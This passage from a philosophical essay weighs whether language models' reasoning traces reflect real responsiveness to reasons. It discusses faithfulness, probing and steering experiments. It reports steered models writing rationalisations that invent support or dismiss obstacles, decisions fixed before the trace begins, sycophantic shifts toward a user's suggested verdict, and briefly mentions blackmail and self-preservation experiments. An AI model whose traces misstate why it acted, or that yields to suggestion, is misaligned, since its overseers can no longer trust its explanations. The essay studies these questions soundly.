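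These results don't directly show what happens in an ordinary run, where the question and the trace agree. But it would be odd if a model that follows the trace in nearly every conflict ignored it when the two agree, because the model would have to use the trace to detect whether they agree.

Blocking the question also doesn't fully remove it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal states at the trace positions still contain information about the question, because the model computed them with access to it. The trace may therefore carry information that isn't in its words. This could also help explain why 39% of answers stayed the same with the dots, although the visible options must have contributed.

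How much each route influences the answer varies with the task and the model. On LogiQA's logic questions, replacing the question changed only 10.4% of Llama's answers, and dots changed 39.6%. On ARC Easy, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed a replaced trace less often than Llama did, changing 79.8% of its answers. Zhao and colleagues address redundancy on a smaller scale. Their sufficiency test disturbs the earlier steps that might otherwise supply the answer.

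Wang and colleagues measure the direct route and also train models not to use it. They define a trace as faithful only if the question affects the answer solely through it. In some training examples, the model is given the original question with a substituted trace and learns to give the wrong answer that the trace supports. After this training, and with the question blocked, replacing the question changed only 0.2% of Llama's answers on ARC Easy.

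This may be a mistake if the aim is a model that responds to good reasons. If a model miscopies the price and writes "six pens at £5 cost £30" in its trace, it needs the question to see that the price is wrong. Models in the fact-checking task could likewise use the evidence in the prompt to overrule a corrupted form. The model could still check the price while it writes the trace, but without the second route it couldn't correct an error that remained when the trace ended. Blocking that route makes a test easier to interpret, but a good reasoner might well benefit from keeping it.

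### Decisions that show before the reasoning starts

The problem is harder if the model has decided before it writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such decisions in models that could call tools (functions such as a weather lookup). On each request, the model had to choose whether to call one. The requests came from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, and included some that none of the available tools could handle.

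The researchers recorded the models' internal activations just before the first token of the trace and trained a probe on them. The probe is a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the model will call a tool. Given one case that ended in a tool call and one that did not, the probe scored the first higher more than 90% of the time for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on both benchmarks, and more than 95% of the time in three of the four model-benchmark combinations. About 5% of the way through the trace, this figure had dropped, but by the end it was close to 100%.

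Prediction alone doesn't show that the decision has been made. Black could predict Jones's choice from a twitch, and Frankfurt says the state behind the twitch may come before the decision and not be part of it. Fischer makes a related point with a version in which Black's device ensures that Jones votes for Reagan. Anyone who knows about the device can predict the vote, but not whether Jones or the device will bring it about. Likewise, a probe can predict that a model will call a tool without showing whether the trace will contribute to the call.

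Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether the early activity affects the decision by steering the model, which means changing its activations while it runs. They took the average activations before decisions to call a tool and subtracted the average before decisions not to call one. Adding a multiple of this difference pushes the model towards a call, and subtracting it pushes the model away. They report that steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the results at the highest steering strength, with 100 cases for each figure.

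| Model | Benchmark | Writes a trace | Calls prevented (%) | Calls induced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | Yes | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | No | 18 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | Yes | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | No | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | Yes | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | Yes | 58 | 79 |

Steering the model in an unrelated direction, taken from true-or-false logic puzzles, reversed no decisions, so the effect did not come just from disturbing it.

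The traces often contained a rationalisation of the new decision. When a user asked to hear "Baby Shark", Qwen3-4B normally wrote that its only tool adjusted the volume, and replied that it could not play the song. Under steering, it wrote about the same limitation but added that the user might want the volume tool anyway, and set the volume to 100.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the steered traces. They agreed on the category for 161 of the calls that steering induced, and in 156 of these the trace either invented support or dismissed an acknowledged obstacle. Some invention may have been unavoidable, because a model that calls a tool when none is suitable has to give a reason and often has to make up details. When steering prevented a call, only 4 of 88 traces fell into these two categories. Another 23 argued fluently for the new decision, and most of the rest hesitated at length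 or changed direction.

### Whether an early leaning makes the trace idle

Esakkiraja and colleagues take their results as evidence that models can decide first and reason afterwards. The steering experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They calculated the steering direction from activations before the trace but kept applying it while the model wrote the trace and chose its action, so the steering could have worked through the reasoning. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it wrote a trace than when it didn't. If the trace had no effect on the action, steering should have succeeded about equally often in both cases.

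Steering also resembles Black's intervention more than an ordinary decision. If Black's device made Jones vote for Reagan, and Jones then gave feeble reasons for the vote, we would learn little about how he votes when the device is off. The "Baby Shark" trace shows that a model can write down a good reason against an action and then argue itself out of it. That is worrying for anyone who relies on traces to explain decisions, but it happened because someone was interfering with the mechanism.

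The probe results are consistent with the reasoning sometimes changing the decision. In more than 80% of cases, the probe detected the same decision before the trace as at the end. That is well above chance, which would be about 50% if a model called tools as often as When2Call's answer key requires. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have overturned the early leaning, or the early probe result may have been wrong. The drop near the start of the trace could mean that the model was reconsidering, or only that the decision was harder to detect from activations at that point.

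The evidence that a trace can change the answer a model is leaning towards is clearer in mathematics. In Bogdan and colleagues' problem about binary digits, the model was heading for a wrong answer until it decided to convert the number to decimal. Choosing whether to call a tool may need less reasoning, because it is often enough to compare the request with a short list of functions, and a model can do much of that while it reads the prompt.

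Such an early decision can also respond to reasons. Before the unsteered "Baby Shark" trace began, the probe estimated the probability of a tool call at only 0.16, which suggests that the model's processing already reflected the lack of a tool that could play music. If the model would have favored a tool call with a music player on the list, its early processing was sensitive to the relevant reason, even if the trace added nothing.

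A researcher could test whether later reasoning can correct an early leaning by steering the model only until the trace begins. If the trace usually brought the model back to its normal decision, it would not be idle. The researcher could also use requests where the model has to work out the decisive reason. Suppose the only tool gives the weather in American cities, and a user asks about the city that hosted the 1968 Summer Olympics. The model may lean towards calling the tool before it works out that the city is in Mexico. If it then declines, but does call the tool when the user asks about the 1996 host, Atlanta, the reasoning has overturned the leaning for a good reason.

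## How much counterfactual sensitivity reflection requires

Suppose a model changes its answer when it reads that the voucher has expired, but not when it reads that the voucher excludes pens. It responds to some good reasons and misses others, as people do. To decide whether this process counts as reflection, we need to know how many good reasons it may miss, and whether reflection involves anything besides responding to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza devised their grades of responsiveness for moral responsibility, but we can try them as standards here.

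### Every good reason, or none

The strictest standard would require a reflective process to respond to every good reason. Someone who spends an evening on a tax return and overlooks one receipt would fail this standard, though she has plainly been reflecting. The standard is also very hard to meet for a system that samples at random. If a model responds correctly to each good reason 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of responding correctly to all of 100 reasons (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

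The most lenient view requires no counterfactual sensitivity and counts a process as reflection if it looks like reflection, with steps, doubts and a conclusion. The models trained on swapped traces reached right answers through invalid steps, which is a good reason to reject this view. Similarly, a person who recites a memorised proof while thinking about something else is not reflecting on the theorem.

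### Why a single success is too little

A model that samples its answers can meet the condition of weak reactivity by luck. Suppose it answers £24 in 1% of runs, whether or not the voucher is valid. If a researcher adds the expiry date and samples 300 answers, there is a 95% chance of seeing £24 at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

The result also depends on the temperature. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between two tokens, so if a single token determines the answer, odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 9,801. The chance of seeing £24 at least once in 300 runs then falls from 95% to about 3%, even though the model's understanding of vouchers hasn't changed.

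The standard therefore needs a threshold above the baseline. Let b be the share of runs that end in £24 before the researcher adds the expiry date, and r the share afterwards. The difference r − b should be larger than chance would explain and large enough to matter. If b is 2% and r is 6%, 100 runs of each kind give 2 and 6 answers of £24, a difference that could easily be chance. With 2,000 runs of each kind, the counts are 40 and 120, which makes chance an implausible explanation, but the model still fails to act on the expiry date 94% of the time.

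No theory specifies exactly how large the difference should be. It is reasonable to expect that a sufficient reason will at least make the answer it supports the most common one. Weaker reasons should have smaller effects. A rumour that the voucher has expired, for example, might justify some hesitation but not a new answer.

### Degrees instead of a cut-off

A fixed cut-off treats a model just above it very differently from one just below. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, keep a low minimum and grade everyone who meets it. They ask why some people seem more to blame than others when all satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. For example, Marcia promises to pick you up at the airport but is depressed and can't get off the couch. Thomas breaks the same promise because one of his favourite films is on television. Thomas seems more to blame,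 even though both know they should go and both are weakly reactive, since each would leave the apartment if it caught fire or if a credible caller offered them $1,000,000 to leave.

Coates and Swenson explain this by asking how much would have had to change for each of them to act on a sufficient reason. Thomas would have gone if he had felt slightly less lazy or if something duller had been on, while Marcia would have needed something like the fire. The smaller the smallest change needed, the more reactive and the more responsible the person is.

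Receptivity also comes in degrees. A wine expert recognises reasons for choosing a bottle that most people would miss. The pattern of reasons a person recognises can also make more or less sense. Someone short of money who thinks a $1,000 Super Bowl ticket is too expensive, but not a $500 one, is harder to understand than someone who rejects both. Coates and Swenson use degrees of receptivity to explain why Alexandra, 14, is less to blame for robbing a shop than Davis, 37. Both would have stopped if they had noticed a security camera, so they are about equally reactive, but Alexandra has a weaker grasp of moral reasons.

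For a model, closeness could mean how little help it needs to correct its answer. One model might change its answer from £19 to £24 after a passing mention of the expiry date. Another might need an instruction to check the voucher, and a third might change only when the user says that £19 is wrong. A researcher could rank these prompts by how much help they give and record the mildest one that works. Counting the added words would be a poor way to rank them, because the single word "not" can reverse a question. Coates and Swenson likewise deny that we can measure the similarity of two situations just by counting the facts they share.

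They also leave standby causes like Frankfurt's Black out of the comparison, because it measures how much the act's actual causes would have to change. By the same reasoning, an unused second route to a model's answer should not lower its grade.

The account's weakness is that it still grades a person's reactivity by one case, the nearest. For the shoplifter who would resist if a stranger were reading a particular novel, that case may be very near, since the stranger may have the novel in her bag. Thomas's nearest case, in which the film is duller, is also odd evidence of reactivity. A duller film removes a temptation without adding any reason to go, so it shows only that he keeps promises when he gives up little by doing so. The distance to the nearest case is a misleading measure of reactivity unless the surrounding cases form a sensible pattern.

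### Three invented models

An invented example shows how much the standards differ. A researcher makes 100 edits to problems that three models normally solve. Of these edits, 40 add a sound new consideration that changes the right answer, 40 plant an error, and 20 paraphrase. Model A changes its answer after 38 of the sound considerations, 36 of the errors and 1 of the paraphrases. Model B changes its answer after 34, 3 and 1 respectively. Model C recognises 38 of the sound considerations in its trace but changes its answer after only 12 of them, and it matches Model B on the other edits.

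| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw change rate, all edits | 75% | 38% | 16% |
| Change rate, sound considerations | 95% | 85% | 30% |
| Change rate, planted errors | 90% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Change rate, paraphrases | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Sound considerations minus planted errors (points) | 5 | 77.5 | 22.5 |

A perfect reasoner would have a raw change rate of 40%. Model A's rate is nearly twice that because its output changes in response to almost anything relevant to the problem, true or false. Subtracting the rate for planted errors shows this. The paraphrase baseline is uncertain, though, because one change in 20 paraphrases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%, which is not far below Model C's 30% for sound considerations.

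| Standard | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on every good reason | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Regularly recognises good reasons, usually acts on them and resists errors | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Regularly recognises good reasons and acts on at least one | Doubtful | Passes | Passes |
| Acts on at least one good reason | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No sensitivity required | Passes | Passes | Passes |

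Model A comes closest to meeting the strictest standard, which is a good reason not to use that standard alone. Its result in the third row is doubtful because, although it handles sufficient reasons well, an interviewer who heard it accept both that the voucher had expired and that 6 × 4 = 26 would struggle to find an understandable pattern.

Model B's pass is provisional, because its six misses may have something in common. Suppose ten of the 40 sound considerations concern conditions on vouchers. If the misses were random, all six would be among those ten about once in 18,000 tries, so that result would be strong evidence of a gap in what the model recognises. The researcher should then repeat those ten edits. If the model never recognises such a condition, it fails the extra requirement that Todd and Tognazzini proposed, which is that there be some case in which it recognises that reason.

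Model C is hard to classify because it meets the condition of regular receptivity with weak reactivity, yet acts on fewer than a third of the considerations it recognises. It resembles the book thief in this respect. When assessing reflection, it seems best to credit Model C with noticing the reasons and to say that its reflection rarely governs its answers. Anyone who relies on those answers needs the standard in the second row.

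### Whether a system must take reasons as reasons

A pocket calculator is extremely sensitive to changes in a sum. If you change 6 × 4 − 5 to 6 × 5 − 5, its answer changes from 19 to 25 every time, but nobody thinks it reflects. Sensitivity to a wider range of changes doesn't seem to be enough for reflection either. A calculator can't react to an expired voucher until a person turns the news into arithmetic, whereas a shop's checkout program may have rules for expiry dates, minimum purchases and membership, and it still doesn't seem to reflect.

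Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, argues that such processes lack something inference requires. A person infers one thing from another only if they take the first to support the second and draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the Taking Condition, and defends it against Hilary Kornblith, who holds that transitions between representations count as reasoning when they depend on what the representations are about. Boghossian's counterexample is a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but he has not inferred it. We can't explain this by saying that the first thought doesn't support the second, because that can also be true of bad reasoning, which still counts as reasoning.

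Boghossian also imagines a creature wired to go straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem does follow from the axioms, but the creature hasn't reasoned its way there. Without a proof, an ordinary person could not make that inference, because they could not see the axioms as supporting the theorem. Boghossian connects this with responsibility, since we can criticise people for how they reason, but not for thoughts that merely occur to them or for how an optical illusion looks to them.

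Other philosophers ask for something similar. Tyler Burge says critical reasoning involves appreciating and assessing reasons as reasons. Christine Korsgaard, quoted in Fleig-Goldstein's *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (2026), describes our capacity to ask whether the grounds of our beliefs and actions are good reasons, and to regulate ourselves accordingly. Forcehimes's *A theory of assessability for reasonableness* (2025) holds that only what critical reasoning produces, as part of its function, can be reasonable or unreasonable.

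Boghossian points out that people mark their inferences with "so" and "therefore". Those words are weak evidence in a trace, since a model can pick them up from its training texts. A different kind of edit would be more informative. Suppose the question says that a shop assistant told the customer the voucher was valid, and the model takes off £5. The researcher then adds that the assistant was talking about another voucher. The assistant still said it, but the remark no longer supports taking off £5. A model that had inferred the £5 reduction from the remark should now drop it, whereas one that merely associates "valid" with taking off £5 would still make it. Boghossian doesn't propose this test, and passing it would not satisfy everyone who accepts his condition. He is inclined to think that taking must rest on an insight that the premises support the conclusion, and no pattern of answers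 could prove that a model has such an insight.

The same article supports a partial defence of Model A. Nobody can hold a long proof in mind at once, so people write the steps down and rely on them later. Boghossian follows Burge in holding that memory then preserves the earlier steps without adding evidence for them. If someone altered a line of my proof overnight, I might well build on it in the morning, and I would still be reasoning. A model that builds on a planted error deep in a long calculation may be relying on its trace in the same way. This defence is weaker when the error contradicts something easy to check, such as a price stated in the question.

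### Whether explicit reflection is overrated

Some philosophers think these demands overstate the role of reflection. Nomy Arpaly uses the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn him in. On her reading, Huck responds to Jim's humanity, which is an excellent reason, and deserves credit for it despite his explicit moral judgment. She and Timothy Schroeder also argue that deliberating is itself something people do for reasons. If acting for a reason always required prior deliberation, a person would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and could never begin.

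Kornblith makes a related point about belief. When people step back to examine their reasons, they use the same kinds of mental processes they are examining, which can be just as biased the second time. By this argument, a sentence such as "let me check whether that is a good reason" in a model's trace is just more text from the same process, and it matters only if it makes the model handle reasons better.

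Boghossian agrees that much reasoning is quick and automatic. Someone who remembers that it rained heavily all night concludes at once that there are puddles, without asking what follows from the rain. He concedes that people in such cases do not notice themselves taking the premise to support the conclusion, but he thinks they must do so, since they still draw the conclusion and can answer for it. Critics object that if this taking is a further belief, the thinker would need another inference to get from it to the conclusion, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, *Inferential transitions* argues that a transition between thoughts already involves implicit taking when a rule built into the system guides it. Explicit taking also requires that the thinker be disposed to endorse the transition.

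Kornblith can also answer the example of the depressive by saying that inference is more flexible than association. The depressive moves from fun to suffering whatever else he learns, whereas someone who infers puddles from rain would stop on hearing that the street has a roof. The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests, because both would expect a reasoner to respond to information about whether one thing supports another. Responding in this way is a plausible minimum for reflection. It excludes the calculator, which never reconsiders whether a subtraction is relevant, and it doesn't require a separate mental faculty. By this standard, Huck would count as responding to a reason without having reflected on it.

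Fleig-Goldstein tries to replace such questions with something easier to measure. He doubts that anyone can yet say which mechanism in an AI system produces an action, or whether that mechanism is suitably sensitive to reasons. He proposes testing for a "meta-reflective capacity", which a system has toward a goal if it keeps performing as well as its limits allow when those limits change. For example, a rule of thumb that works for a chess program when it looks five moves ahead may work poorly when it can look fifty ahead. A program with this capacity would then switch to a better method.

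He argues that the capacity is both necessary and sufficient for commitment to a norm, and that it comes in degrees. For example, one vegan would eat meat if nothing else were available, while another would rather starve. The first is less committed if they would give in to every pressure that the second would, and to some that the second would resist. He does not rank two people when each would give in to some pressure that the other would resist.

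A researcher could apply this to a reasoning model by lowering the limit on the length of its trace and checking whether it chooses a shorter method or simply runs out of space. But the proposal seems too permissive. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, a system that adapts in this way to win at chess has a normative commitment to winning. A program could adapt like this because its designers gave it a good rule for managing its resources, which brings back the problem of the calculator. The test measures how flexibly a system pursues a goal but doesn't show whether it can recognise that a reason is bad.

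### Whether some of the reasons must be moral

Fischer and Ravizza require that some of the reasons an agent recognises be moral ones. This makes sense in a theory of moral responsibility, because it would be odd to resent someone for ignoring considerations they could never grasp, but it makes little sense as a general condition on reflection. A mathematician looking for a gap in a proof is reflecting, whether or not she understands promises or cruelty. Reflecting on a moral question does require recognising moral reasons, just as a model answering a question about vouchers has to understand vouchers.

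In moral cases, too, people can be responsible for what they do even if they reflect poorly on it. Coates and Swenson consider the objection that their account would excuse racists, who often fail to see that they have reason to treat people equally. They reply that someone who dulled this ability through choices made when they could see the reasons clearly remains highly responsible. Someone raised in the slave-owning South is also to blame, though perhaps less than a racist today. But this history doesn't make either person better at reflecting on how to treat others now. Similarly, an edit test measures what a model can recognise now, regardless of who is to blame for its failures.

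### Tests on moral judgments

There is far less evidence on moral questions than on mathematics, science and logic, where von Recum and colleagues alone collected millions of continuations. Macar and colleagues ran the main experiments that edited traces about moral choices. They studied blackmail and whistleblowing, and found that statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. Other studies change the prompt and have the model write a new trace.

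Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, did this with everyday ethical disputes from Scruples, a collection of real-life situations in which members of an online community judged whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. The researchers asked two small models the same question with and without an added remark from the user: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

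| Model | Agreement with the community, no suggestion (%) | Agreement with suggestion (%) | Responses that acknowledged the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.2 | 72.6 | at least 4 of 500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.3 | 62.5 | at least 113 of 500 |

The test set has 2,500 disputes, so even the smaller drop is about three times the typical sampling error. Many more answers may have changed than the drops indicate, because changes towards the community's verdict cancel out changes away from it. The counts of acknowledgements are minimums, since the researchers read only the matches from a search for words such as "user" and "suggest".

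Im and colleagues then looked for the suggestion's influence by holding a response fixed and comparing the probabilities the model gave to each next word with and without the suggestion. In a dispute about a passenger who complained of a delay in front of the flight attendants, simulating the removal of the suggestion made Gemma more likely to describe the attendants' poor "behavior" than their poor "service". So a suggestion can change how a model describes the facts without appearing as a reason.

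Much of the influence they could locate was in unexpected places, such as the wording of the final question, line breaks and punctuation. Replacing the model's activations at these points with those from the other version of the prompt removed 16% of the difference in probabilities for Gemma and 19% for DeepSeek, so most of the effect remains unexplained. Replacing the same number of activations at random points removed much less of the difference.

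A stranger's opinion is some evidence about how a community will judge a dispute, so a model may reasonably give it a little weight. DeepSeek lost almost ten points of agreement, which suggests that it gave the opinion too much. But the suggestion adds no new fact about the dispute, so it is more like the planted errors than the sound considerations. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models would respond to a good moral reason.

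Testing this for moral judgments is harder than testing it for arithmetic, because people disagree about the right answers. A researcher could use facts that clearly count for or against an action, even if the overall verdict is disputed. Learning that the author had promised to keep a secret should make it more likely that she was wrong to reveal it, and learning that the secret put a child in danger should make it less likely. The test would check which way each fact moved the model's judgment and compare that with the effect of irrelevant details, such as the day of the week.

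An earlier experiment, in Porter's *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), did vary the facts. Porter gave four models a dilemma in which a self-driving car must either hit two pedestrians or go off a cliff and kill its passenger. All four sacrificed the passenger, but when the passenger was the model's own mother, they all hit the pedestrians. Porter then raised the number of pedestrians until the models switched back, which took between 3 and 20 pedestrians. After friends put pressure on the models, it took between 5 and 500.

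Porter concludes that the models show reason-responsiveness and other features of free will, though she cautions that the sample of models and dilemmas was small. The models did at least treat more deaths as a stronger reason, which is sensible. But Porter also counts a shift under social pressure as evidence of responsiveness, even though the models called that pressure an undue influence when she asked them to review their decisions. Under this method, only a model whose decisions never changed would count against the hypothesis, so Model A would pass easily.

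The numbers that the models used to justify their choices are also doubtful. Porter asked them to rate each outcome from −100 to +100, but two models gave ratings below −100. In the version with friends, ChatGPT-4 rated both outcomes at −100 and still reported a definite choice. These models are long out of date, and the study is mainly of interest as an early attempt to apply this kind of theory to language models.

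### Whether reasons guide language models at all

Other writers think no such experiment could succeed, because language models are the wrong kind of thing. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, contrasts a "mechanistic" view of agency, on which an agent processes information and acts on it, with a "volitional" view, on which an agent decides according to its own desires. Dai argues that AI cannot be an ethical agent on the volitional view, and that even on the mechanistic view it fails the conditions for responsibility, which include enough control to act on its judgments. This argument is about accountability, so a system that fails these conditions could still respond to reasons in the narrower sense that edit tests measure.

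Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, denies that they reason. He describes a language model as a function from the text so far to probabilities for the next token, and treats its apparent logic as statistical regularity that it learned from data. He proposes two measures of that regularity. If P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after a rewording that preserves the logic, their distance should be no more than some small ε:

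½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)| ≤ ε

The model should also give a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some small δ, to any conclusion that follows from the text by a valid rule. If we apply the distance measure to final answers, a model that gives £19 a probability of 0.90 before a rewording and 0.84 afterwards, with the rest on £24 both times, has a distance of 0.06. A model that always answers £19 would have a distance of 0 but would fail the other condition if the price of the pens were changed to £5. Together, the two measures therefore test much the same thing as comparing sound considerations with edits that should change nothing.

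Højer thinks that passing would show only that the learned probabilities are stable, because training rewards likely text and does not enforce logic. That is a good reason not to assume that a model will be consistent, but it doesn't settle what a consistent model is doing. His description of the model is also very general. A similar description fits any system with a limited memory whose next step depends on its current state, which may include people.

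Keshet (2026) makes the broadest objection in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments, and that making commitments requires states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, but it isn't mistaken in the way a person is who says there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. He argues that random sampling doesn't change this, because it makes the output less predictable without making it the model's own. He is surely right about sampling, since a model that arrives at £24 by chance has not responded to the fact that the voucher has expired.

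Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models. A model may generate several solutions and pick the most frequent or consistent one, but he thinks it does not weigh them as competing reasons. He considers the compatibilist reply that an action can be free if a reasons-responsive process causes it, and he accepts Fischer and Ravizza's general approach. But he argues that statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern what models do.

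On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, whether a process responds to reasons depends on what it would do if the reasons were different. Keshet argues instead from how models work and are trained, and he cites no experiments that vary the reasons. A statistical process might track reasons well or badly, just as a process made of neurons might. His account of training also fits reasoning models poorly. He describes models that learn to predict human text and never sample during training, but reinforcement learning trains reasoning models on their own sampled outputs.

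Keshet says that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. A researcher could test this by showing the model both statements and seeing whether it withdraws one, finds a relevant difference between the cases, or defends both without noticing the conflict. A model that regularly found real differences, and admitted it when there were none, would have the capacity that Keshet denies. It might still lack commitments, since it could forget the exchange when the conversation ended.
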